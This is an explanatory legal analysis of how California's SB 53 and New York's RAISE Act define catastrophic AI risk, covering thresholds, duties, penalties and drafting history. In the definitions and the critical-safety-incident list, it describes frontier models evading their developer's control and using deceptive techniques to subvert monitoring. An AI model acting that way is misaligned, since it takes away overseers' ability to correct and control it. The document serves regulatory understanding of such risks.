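# How California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act Define Catastrophic AI Risk

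## The two laws and what the definition does in them

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws that regulate the companies developing the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Both require those companies to disclose how they handle "catastrophic risk", which the two laws define identically. Under the definition, the harm must reach a set size, such as more than 50 deaths, and a model must bring it about in one of a few listed ways.

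California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin's client note *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

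New York's route was less direct. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers had agreed to amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The March bill repealed and replaced the December text, so a summary of the RAISE Act from before 2026 may well describe a law that never took effect.

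### Who the laws cover

Coverage starts with foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modification by the developer. So if a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model, even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

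A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much computing power. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than 500 million dollars of gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory with a rich parent company therefore counts as large, and a start-up whose revenue first passes that amount in 2026 becomes large in 2027.

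National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out that a business does not become a frontier developer merely by buying or using another company's AI product. New York's act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research, and Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium. SB 53 has no equivalent exemptions.

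From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". From 2028, the office that administers New York's act will publish an annual report, which can recommend changes to any part of the act.

### The definition in plain terms

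A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes more than one billion dollars of property damage or loss. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer must be contributing materially to it by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. In the incident itself, the model must do at least one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon; carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

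This summary follows the enacted California text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy from an online archive of AI laws, and the final New York text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Under the definition, a risk must meet both a size test, measured in people, dollars and incidents, and a conduct test, which concerns what the model does. The statutes then exclude risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and risk of harm from a model combined with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

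### The duties that turn on the definition

The longest document that the laws require is the frontier AI framework, which only large frontier developers have to produce. The laws define it as a set of documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the definition of catastrophic risk determines what the whole document is about. A company may discuss other dangers in it, but neither state requires this. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the company would consider a model able to pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies in response, its use of outside assessors, and the risk from models that it runs internally, including a model that circumvents oversight. In California the framework must describe how the company "approaches" these topics. New York is a little more demanding and requires a description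 "in detail" of how the company "handles" them. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Most of the required contents have nothing to do with catastrophic risk: a website, a means of contact, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. The definition starts to matter for large frontier developers, which must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A developer can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies commonly issue with a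 new model.

Some of the risk arises before release, while only a company's own staff and systems are using a model. Large frontier developers must therefore send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California developers send it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), while New York's law requires sending it to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS). Both states exempt these summaries from public-records requests, so outsiders can see the framework and the release reports but not the summaries.

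All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same two offices. "Critical safety incident" has its own definition, and only part of it depends on the definition of catastrophic risk.

A frontier developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk, and a large one may not mislead about its compliance with its own framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The rule is not limited to official filings, so on its face it covers interviews and blog posts. But a company that misleads people about a danger outside the definition does not break this rule, though it may break other laws.

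Only California's act protects whistleblowers. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

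California's whistleblower chapter, in the Labor Code, has its own copy of the definition of "catastrophic risk", which refers to a foundation model where the main definition refers to a frontier model. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of the company's smaller models, trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, that the framework need not cover.

### Deadlines, penalties and enforcement

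The two states' duties are close to identical, but their clocks and fines are not.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Reports go to | Cal OES | DIGIT, within DFS |
| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
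| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to |
| Civil penalty, large frontier developers only | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for each later one |
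| Missing or false disclosure statement | No such filing | $1,000 a day, plus any assessments owed |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; DIGIT for disclosure statements |

New York gives companies less time to report an incident, and the clock starts earlier. It starts once a company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if its investigation is unfinished. The internal-use summaries are due 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter under current DFS guidance, according to National Law Review.

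New York's RAISE Act introduced the disclosure statement. A large frontier developer has to register with DIGIT, name its owners and contacts, renew the filing at least every two years, and pay a share of the office's running costs. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by 1 January 2027, through a portal the state has already opened. On 17 November 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to lead enforcement of the act (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

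New York's office also has broader power to add to the law than Cal OES does. It can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. SB 53 authorises Cal OES to adopt regulations only to let developers meet a comparable federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's.

The main penalty clause in both acts applies to large frontier developers alone. A frontier developer with 400 million dollars of revenue still has to publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but neither act attaches a civil penalty to its failure to do so. (California's whistleblower provisions are different: an employee can sue a frontier developer of any size.)

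### No ban, and no liability for the harm itself

Neither statute prohibits a company from building or releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. A company that finds such a risk has to assess it, manage it as its framework describes, and disclose a summary. An analysis of an earlier SB 53 text for a California State Assembly committee described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency", and the enacted version fits that description.

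The duty to comply with the framework gives the laws some control over conduct. If a company's framework commits it to withhold any model above a given capability threshold until certain safeguards are in place, and the company releases one without them, it has violated the act and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. But companies write their own commitments, so one with a vaguer framework could release an equally dangerous model without a violation, as long as its framework covers the required topics and the company follows it.

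New York's one outright prohibition bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Compliance depends on paperwork and a fee, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

If a model materially contributed to an attack that killed 60 people, its developer would owe no penalty under either act, provided it had assessed the risk, followed its framework, made no misleading statements and reported the incident on time. New York's act expressly creates no private right of action and lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Victims could still sue under other law, such as negligence, because both acts leave existing duties and remedies in place. Those claims would not depend on whether the event fits the definition of catastrophic risk.

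### A risk and an event

"Catastrophic risk" is a term for something that might happen. A developer judges it in advance, from tests of the model and estimates of how people might use it, and the risk can exist for years without anyone coming to harm. "Critical safety incident" is a term for something that has happened. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), resulting in death or bodily injury;
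- harm that occurs when a catastrophic risk materialises;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The same facts can count as a catastrophic risk but not an incident, or the reverse. If a company's tests show that an unreleased model could guide a competent chemist through making a nerve agent, the company may well have a catastrophic risk to manage and summarise, but no incident has occurred, so neither the 15-day nor the 72-hour reporting deadline applies. If a thief copies a model's weights and one person dies as a result, the company has an incident to report, regardless of whether 50 people could have died.

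The terms are still connected. Harm from a materialised risk and deception by a model are reportable only if they involve catastrophic risk, so anyone deciding whether to report such an event has to apply the definition of catastrophic risk first. The word "incident" adds to the confusion because it also appears in that definition, where "single incident" means a hypothetical future event.

An alert on the final RAISE Act from the law firm Wiley confuses the definition of catastrophic risk with that of a critical safety incident. It lists evading control as part of the definition of catastrophic risk, but only when it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". In the bill, those words apply to the critical safety incident involving deception. Adding them to the definition of catastrophic risk would make that definition circular and its evading-control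 criterion harder to meet. Anyone applying the definition should work from the statutory text.

### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The term appears nowhere in SB 53 or the final RAISE Act, including their definitions of catastrophic risk. The closest either law comes is requiring that a foundation model be designed for "generality of output", which concerns the breadth of a model's uses and requires no particular level of ability. A company takes on no new duties under these laws by announcing that it has built AGI. A model that falls well short of AGI can still pose a catastrophic risk if it has passed the computing threshold and is good enough at one dangerous thing, such as breaking into computer networks unsupervised.

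## How the wording changed from SB 1047 to the enacted laws

The definition that both states now use grew out of SB 1047, the 2024 bill by California State Senator Scott Wiener that Newsom vetoed. Wiener also wrote SB 53, which changed almost every part of the wording: the casualty and dollar thresholds, what counts as one event, and what a model has to do. Most of the changes narrowed the definition, but two important ones widened it by lowering the casualty threshold and adding models that evade control.

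### "Critical harm" in SB 1047

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, an early version of SB 1047 defined a model as having a "hazardous capability" if people could use it to cause certain harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without the model. The harms included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the same amount of damage from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a human. A developer therefore had to estimate how hard the same attack would be for someone without access to the model.

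The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and by then the comparison had gone from the main definition. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), uses the term "critical harm" for any of four harms that a covered model causes or "materially" enables:

- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties";
- mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model conducts the attack or provides "precise instructions" for it;
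- mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage from a model that acts with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if its conduct would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence when committed by a human;
- "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity".

SB 1047 does not define "mass casualties", so a developer could not tell from the text whether 20 deaths would be enough. The weapons item also has no dollar threshold. A radiological device that made part of a city unusable but hurt few people would therefore have counted only under the final catch-all item.

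SB 1047's catch-all could have covered a disaster that nobody had thought of in 2024. But unlike a disclosure law, SB 1047 prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for most purposes, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A company would have had to decide what was "comparable" to mass casualties before it knew whether a release was legal. SB 53 has no catch-all, and I think this omission narrows the definition more than any other change between the two bills.

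SB 1047 kept part of the comparison with a world without the model, as an exclusion for information that is "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. SB 53 later adopted a similar exclusion with two differences. Under SB 1047, the other source could be anything except a covered model or a derivative of one, so a smaller chatbot would have qualified. Under SB 53, it has to be something other than a foundation model, so a company cannot excuse dangerous output because a weaker chatbot gives the same answer. This makes SB 53's definition slightly wider. SB 53 also dropped the "ordinary person", which probably makes its definition slightly narrower, because information that only a specialist could find may now count as public.

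SB 1047 also adjusted its dollar figures for inflation every year from 2026. SB 53's definition has no such adjustment, so its one-billion-dollar threshold will fall in real terms.

### The veto and the California Report

Newsom's veto message objected mainly to which models SB 1047 covered, and had little to do with its definition of harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, reproduces much of the message. Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, while "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was running in a high-risk setting and was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities. The quoted passages do not criticise the bill's mass-casualty, 500 million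 dollar or catch-all provisions. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. It published its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. The Assembly committee's staff relied on the report's advice that policymakers concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. The passages the staff quoted contain no casualty figure or dollar amount.

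The report probably had more influence on the definition's list of model conduct. Supporters of SB 53, led by its co-sponsor Secure AI Project, quoted the report's statement that some risks have "unclear but growing evidence", including "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control", and described these as the risks SB 53 was meant to address. SB 1047's critical harms already included hacking and biological weapons, but not loss of control. Under SB 1047, a model acting other than at a user's request could be a reportable safety incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, but evading control was not added to the listed conduct until SB 53.

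The July version of SB 53 included a finding that there is "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks. The enacted bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), uses the more cautious phrase "there is concern" instead. The change does not affect the definition of catastrophic risk, and the committee's analyses do not explain it.

### SB 53 in July 2025

The text of 8 July 2025 put the definition in two places. A catastrophic risk was a "foreseeable and material risk" that a large developer's activities would "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or to more than one billion dollars "in damage to rights in money or property". The harm had to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability". A separate definition then listed the dangerous capabilities, which were a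 foundation model's capacity to:

- provide "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon;
- "conduct or assist in a cyberattack";
- engage, "with limited human intervention", in conduct that would be extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony if a human committed it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The enacted laws add a casualty figure to SB 1047's wording and double its dollar figure. They also count property damage caused by weapons, where SB 1047 counted it only for cyberattacks and crimes. They cover a narrower class of crimes but no longer require a cyberattack to be on critical infrastructure. This second change widens the definition considerably, since an attack on a bank's customers or a retailer's payment system could count if the losses were large enough.

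The committee's staff defended the list by arguing that each item would once have required expert-level knowledge. A search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, they wrote, but a frontier model could guide that person through manufacturing an unknown one. They described the threshold as high, so that the bill would capture "only the most dire situations", but did not explain why this meant 100 people or one billion dollars.

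At the same hearing, the committee then lowered the casualty figure from 100 people to 50 through amendments that Wiener had agreed to. The staff explained the major amendments at length, including capability thresholds, a revenue threshold and third-party audits. The new casualty figure appears only in the marked-up bill text, after a heading about "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". In their discussion, the staff did not give a reason for the change or identify who asked for it. The change was substantive because it brought an attack that killed or seriously injured 70 people, for example, within the definition.

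The same amendments replaced "damage to rights in money or property" with "damage to, or loss of, property", and defined property as tangible or intangible. Removing "rights in money" makes it harder to count a purely financial loss, but adding "loss of" makes clear that stolen property counts even if it is undamaged. The staff again gave no reason for the change.

### What the opponents asked for

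Two groups of opponents attacked the July definition. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, called it "vague and overreaching" and singled out evasion of human control as an abstract risk with no clear technical criteria. Some of its letter seems to address a different draft, because it quotes a "materially likely" standard and criticises a $100 million threshold for computing costs, neither of which is in the July text. The objection about evading control did apply to that text, but the legislature kept the item.

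The California Chamber of Commerce and other technology trade groups made more specific complaints. They said the bill used three overlapping terms (catastrophic risk, dangerous capability and critical safety incident) and should use fewer. They also objected that "assist in a cyberattack" and crime with "limited human intervention" covered things that existing software could already do, and that listing a scheme or course of conduct alongside a single incident was contradictory and ended up "vastly expanding the scope of the bill". The groups wanted the definition to exclude, among other things, blackmail, theft by deception, cyber threats, publicly available data and "nonmaterial contribution".

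The coalition's underlying argument was about marginal risk. It quoted the same sentence of the California Report as the committee's staff but drew the opposite conclusion. The staff thought the list met the standard because frontier models could do expert work that older tools could not. The coalition disagreed because people already use computers and the internet to disrupt infrastructure with ransomware, so a model that helps with ransomware may add nothing new. I think the coalition had the stronger argument about the July wording, which did not exclude public information. It also set no minimum for "assist", so it could include a model that corrected a few lines of an experienced attacker's code.

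### SB 53 in September 2025

By 5 September the bill had the definition that became law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of 11 September, the committee's second analysis under that title, attributes the narrowing of the bill to a wish "to address opposition concerns". It lists changes to the definitions among the concessions but does not match any of them to a particular opponent. The match with the Chamber of Commerce coalition's July letter is close, though:

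- **One event.** "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" became "single incident". This narrowed the definition, and the coalition had complained about exactly these words.
- **Cyberattacks.** Assistance dropped out. A cyberattack now counts only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal group that uses a model as a skilled assistant, with its own people directing the attack, is no longer covered by this item.
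- **Autonomous crime.** "Limited human intervention" became the same "no meaningful" standard. "Serious or violent felony" also went, and murder, assault, extortion and theft remained. Arson, which California can treat as a violent felony, is therefore no longer covered as such.
- **Terms.** The separate definition of "dangerous capability" disappeared, and its contents moved into "catastrophic risk". The wording now refers to an incident in which a model is "doing" one of the listed things, where the earlier text referred to its capacity to do them.
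- **Exclusions.** Information that is publicly accessible from other sources, and harm to which the model "did not materially contribute" when combined with other software, are both now outside the definition. They correspond to the coalition's requests about public data and nonmaterial contribution.

The new exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" may also come from the coalition. Its July list includes the phrase "federation operation", which could be a misprint for something about federal operations, but this is a guess. The bill also gained a rule that a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. That rule is worded to apply to the whole chapter and is separate from the three exclusions in the definition.

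The coalition did not get every change it wanted. The law still covers blackmail as extortion, theft by deception as "theft by false pretense", and autonomous cyberattacks. By September, the coalition's letter, as excerpted by the committee, focused instead on developer size, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties. It mentioned catastrophic risk mainly to object that the whistleblower standard was subjective. This suggests that the changes had met most of its earlier objections, although it still opposed the bill unless amended.

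The change to the cyberattack item made the staff's justification outdated. Their September analysis repeats the July passage about models writing the code for a virus or malware, but a model that only writes malware for a human attacker no longer meets that item. The analysis also uses the old phrase "rights in money or property" in its commentary, although its list of definitions has the new wording. Anyone using these analyses to interpret the definition should therefore check each passage against the enacted text.

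Another change went against both the coalition and Newsom's veto message. The July text covered risk from any foundation model of a large developer. The September text covers only frontier models, but from developers of any revenue. Its main definition of "catastrophic risk" therefore excludes the smaller, specialised models that Newsom had warned about. The legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, writing that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed".

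The definition of catastrophic risk also lost some of its effect on fines. Under the July amendments, a knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or a catastrophic risk carried a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $10 million after that. The fine for an unknowing violation that created no such risk was limited to $10,000. The enacted law instead sets a single maximum of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. The legislature also narrowed the range of incidents that must be reported.

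### New York's two definitions

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least one billion dollars of damage to rights in money or property. A frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm in one of two ways. The first was the creation or use of a CBRN weapon. The second was conduct with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human committed it. Like SB 1047, the act covered any crime that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence, including soliciting or aiding such a crime. It had no separate item for cyberattacks or for evading control, and no catch-all.

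The March 2026 amendment replaced all of this with California's definition. The table sets out the successive texts in order.

| | SB 1047 (passed August 2024, vetoed) | RAISE Act (passed June 2025) | SB 53 (text of 8 July 2025) | SB 53 as enacted (September 2025) and RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
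| People | "Mass casualties", no number | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | More than 100 killed or seriously injured; 50 under the 16 July amendments | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million of damage, but not for weapons | At least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property |
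| One event | No such limit; a "series of cyberattacks" counts | No such limit | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one |
| Cyberattack | On critical infrastructure; conducting it or giving precise instructions | Only if it is a crime in the class below | Conducting or assisting in any | Conducting any, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
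| Crimes by the model | Any requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Any requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |
| Human role in those crimes | Limited oversight, intervention or supervision | No meaningful intervention | Limited intervention | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision |
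| Evading control | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Catch-all | Yes | No | No | No |
| Main exclusions | Public information; other software without material contribution | Some harm by intervening human actors | None | Public information; lawful federal activity; other software without material contribution |

New York's amendment widened the definition by cutting the casualty figure by about half and adding evasion of control. Most of its other changes narrowed it. The harm now has to come from a single incident, and help with a weapon has to be expert-level. The amendment also replaced the broad class of crimes with four crimes and cyberattacks, so a model whose reckless conduct caused a chemical plant to explode, for example, would have fitted the June wording more easily than the current wording.

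The public reasons for New York's change are general. Hochul objected to obligations "without adequate specificity," which fits the move from an open class of crimes to a short list. A shared definition also lets a company operating in both states assess one set of risks and write one framework. Neither reason explains the lower casualty figure, which New York adopted along with the rest of California's text.

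## Applying the size test: 50 people, one billion dollars, one incident

A risk passes the size test if it is foreseeable and material, the developer's activity would materially contribute to the harm, and a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than one billion dollars in property damage or loss.

Neither statute defines "foreseeable", "material", "materially contribute", "serious injury" or "incident", and no court has yet interpreted them in this setting. A judge would probably start with the decades of negligence, securities and insurance cases that interpret similar words. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, which may lead them to decide close questions in favor of coverage.

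On the law podcast *Scaling Laws*, Wiener described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). Because SB 53 is a transparency law, companies will usually apply the test before judges do, and before anyone is hurt. A court would normally consider the definition only if the Attorney General sued over something like a missing assessment or an unreported incident, or if an employee sued over retaliation.

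### Is the risk foreseeable and material?

In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a negligence case, a car crashed into a telephone booth and injured the man inside. The California Supreme Court held that only the general character of the event had to be foreseeable, and that a harm can be foreseeable without being probable. By the same reasoning, a nerve agent attack is foreseeable if a reasonably careful developer would expect someone to try to use its model to make a nerve agent, even if the developer could not predict which group or which agent.

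The definition does not specify whose foresight counts, or at what date. Under negligence law, the standard is what a reasonable person would have anticipated, so a company could not avoid the definition by declining to test its model. A dangerous ability that nobody in the field has thought to test for may stay outside the definition until someone publishes evidence of it. After that, every developer with a similar model would have difficulty calling the risk unforeseeable.

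"Material" has its best-known legal meaning in securities law, where it describes information that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that deciding whether uncertain merger talks are material requires weighing both the probability of the merger and its magnitude. If courts apply that approach to SB 53, a small chance of a very large harm can be material.

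Neither state sets a minimum probability or a period over which to measure it. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year comes to about 3 percent over 30 years, and a company could report either figure.

The size test also depends on how likely the harm is to exceed the threshold, which is different from the average harm. A company might estimate that a certain cyberattack would cause 200 million dollars of property damage in 85 percent of cases and 1.5 billion dollars in the other 15 percent. The average is 395 million dollars, well below the one-billion-dollar threshold. But if the attack itself is reasonably likely, a 15 percent chance of exceeding the threshold is hard to dismiss as immaterial.

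### Would the developer's activity materially contribute?

Goodwin's summary of SB 53 replaces "will materially contribute to" with "could cause". This is misleading because a contribution can be material without being the main cause. QOSHE's *What is the worst-case scenario for AI?* (2025), a repost of a Vox article written before the bill became law, comes closer by describing a frontier model that "plays a meaningful role". It adds that courts would have to work out how to determine fault.

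Under California's standard jury instruction on causation, the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial factor but not necessarily the only cause. The House of Lords used almost the same words as SB 53 in a Scottish case, *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956). A foundry worker had developed lung disease from two sources of dust, and his employer was at fault for only one. The court held that it was enough for that dust to have contributed materially, meaning more than negligibly. The decision does not bind American courts, but it shows that lawyers have long read "material contribution" as a fairly low bar.

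Suppose a group with its own chemist has failed for a year to stabilise a toxic agent, and they learn how from a model. The model's contribution is material even though the group supplied the chemist, the money and the intention. It would be trivial if the model had only corrected the grammar in the group's notes.

The harder case is a group that would have succeeded without the developer's model. Under California's jury instruction, conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. A developer could therefore argue that its model made no difference because a rival's model would have given the same help. The exclusion for public information suggests that the legislature did not want to accept this excuse, since it applies only to information available from a source "other than a foundation model". But the exclusion covers only information, so a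 developer could still make this argument about an autonomous cyberattack.

The contribution also has to come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. If a thief copies a model's weights from a company's poorly protected server and uses the model in an attack, the company's storage of the model may have materially contributed to the harm, even though the company never released the model.

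The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a large developer hold someone else responsible for a harm, but this provision is in the section on violations and does not change the definition. A developer can hold the terrorist responsible after an attack, but it still has to assess beforehand the risk that terrorists will use its model.

### How many people?

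The threshold is more than 50 people, so the minimum is 51. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* and Johnson's *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* both incorrectly give it as "50 or more". Summaries of New York's law that use the figure "100 or more", such as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, describe the law before the March 2026 amendment.

Deaths and serious injuries count together. Counting only deaths is a more serious mistake. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives the threshold as "more than fifty deaths", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the same mistake in the synopsis of its September 2025 analysis, although it quoted the definition correctly a page later. An attack that kills 30 people and seriously injures 25 meets the threshold, with a total of 55. If it kills 30 and seriously injures 20, it falls short because the total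 must exceed 50. Someone who is badly hurt and later dies counts once.

An incident can meet the size test through either casualties or property damage, but the definition does not combine the two. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold, although most people would consider it worse than one that destroyed $1.1 billion of property and hurt nobody.

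A drafter could cause trouble here by leaving "serious injury" undefined, because the two states use different definitions in other laws:

- California's workplace-safety law treats an injury as serious if it requires a hospital stay for more than observation or tests.
- California's criminal law has a list for "serious bodily injury" that includes concussion and broken bones.
- New York's criminal law is stricter. It defines "serious physical injury" as one that creates a substantial risk of death or causes death or lasting harm, such as protracted impairment of health.
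- New York's motor-insurance law uses the exact phrase "serious injury" and includes any fracture.

Suppose a chlorine release kills 10 people and puts 45 in hospital for two nights of treatment, and all 45 recover fully. Under California's workplace definition of serious injury, the deaths and serious injuries total 55. Under New York's criminal definition, the total may be little more than 10 if few of the 45 were ever in danger of dying. The same definition of catastrophic risk could therefore cover this incident in California but not in New York. For a company that wants one assessment for both states, the broader reading is the better choice, since the laws are about disclosure and the company loses little by assessing a borderline risk.

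### How many dollars, and of what?

A dollar loss counts only if it is "damage to, or loss of, property". In the codified California text on Counsel Stack, property means "tangible or intangible property", and New York's definition is the same. Tangible property includes buildings, machines and vehicles. Intangible property includes patents, bank balances and, on most views, data. Money also counts. California's Civil Code lists it as personal property, and the conduct test in the definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by false pretense, which usually means tricking people out of money.

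A fall in the value of equity does not count toward the one billion dollars. California sets this rule in section 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code and repeats it for the whistleblower chapter in section 1107.2 of the Labor Code. New York's version is in section 1423 of the General Business Law. If a model's cyberattack cuts a company's market value by five billion dollars and does no other damage, none of that loss counts. If the same attack also destroys 1.2 billion dollars' worth of the company's data and equipment, only the 1.2 billion counts.

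The rule excludes equity's "loss of value", so it probably does not exclude stolen shares. If a model empties someone's brokerage account, that person has lost the shares themselves, whatever happens to their price. It is less clear whether a fall in the price of bonds, currencies or houses counts. A company could argue that a fall in price never damages property and that the legislature mentioned equity only to remove doubt. The opposing argument is that excluding only equity implies that other losses of value can count. No court has decided the question.

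Lost business raises a similar question and probably matters more, because it accounts for much of the cost of a large cyberattack. Suppose an attack closes a chain of shops for a week and costs it 300 million dollars in sales, but damages none of its buildings, stock or data.

The case against counting the 300 million dollars is stronger. Courts usually distinguish property damage from pure economic loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a leaking gas well lost income when thousands of residents moved away. The California Supreme Court refused to let them recover that income in negligence because the loss did not result from injury to anyone's person or property. Legislators can also count lost revenue expressly, as the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does by defining "loss" to include revenue lost because of an interruption of service. SB 53 has no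 similar provision.

However, "intangible property" is a broad term. The California code that contains SB 53 also declares that the goodwill of a business is property. A bank that permanently lost its customers' trust after an attack could argue that its goodwill was damaged. This argument might cover the loss of customers who never came back, but it would not cover a week of poor sales.

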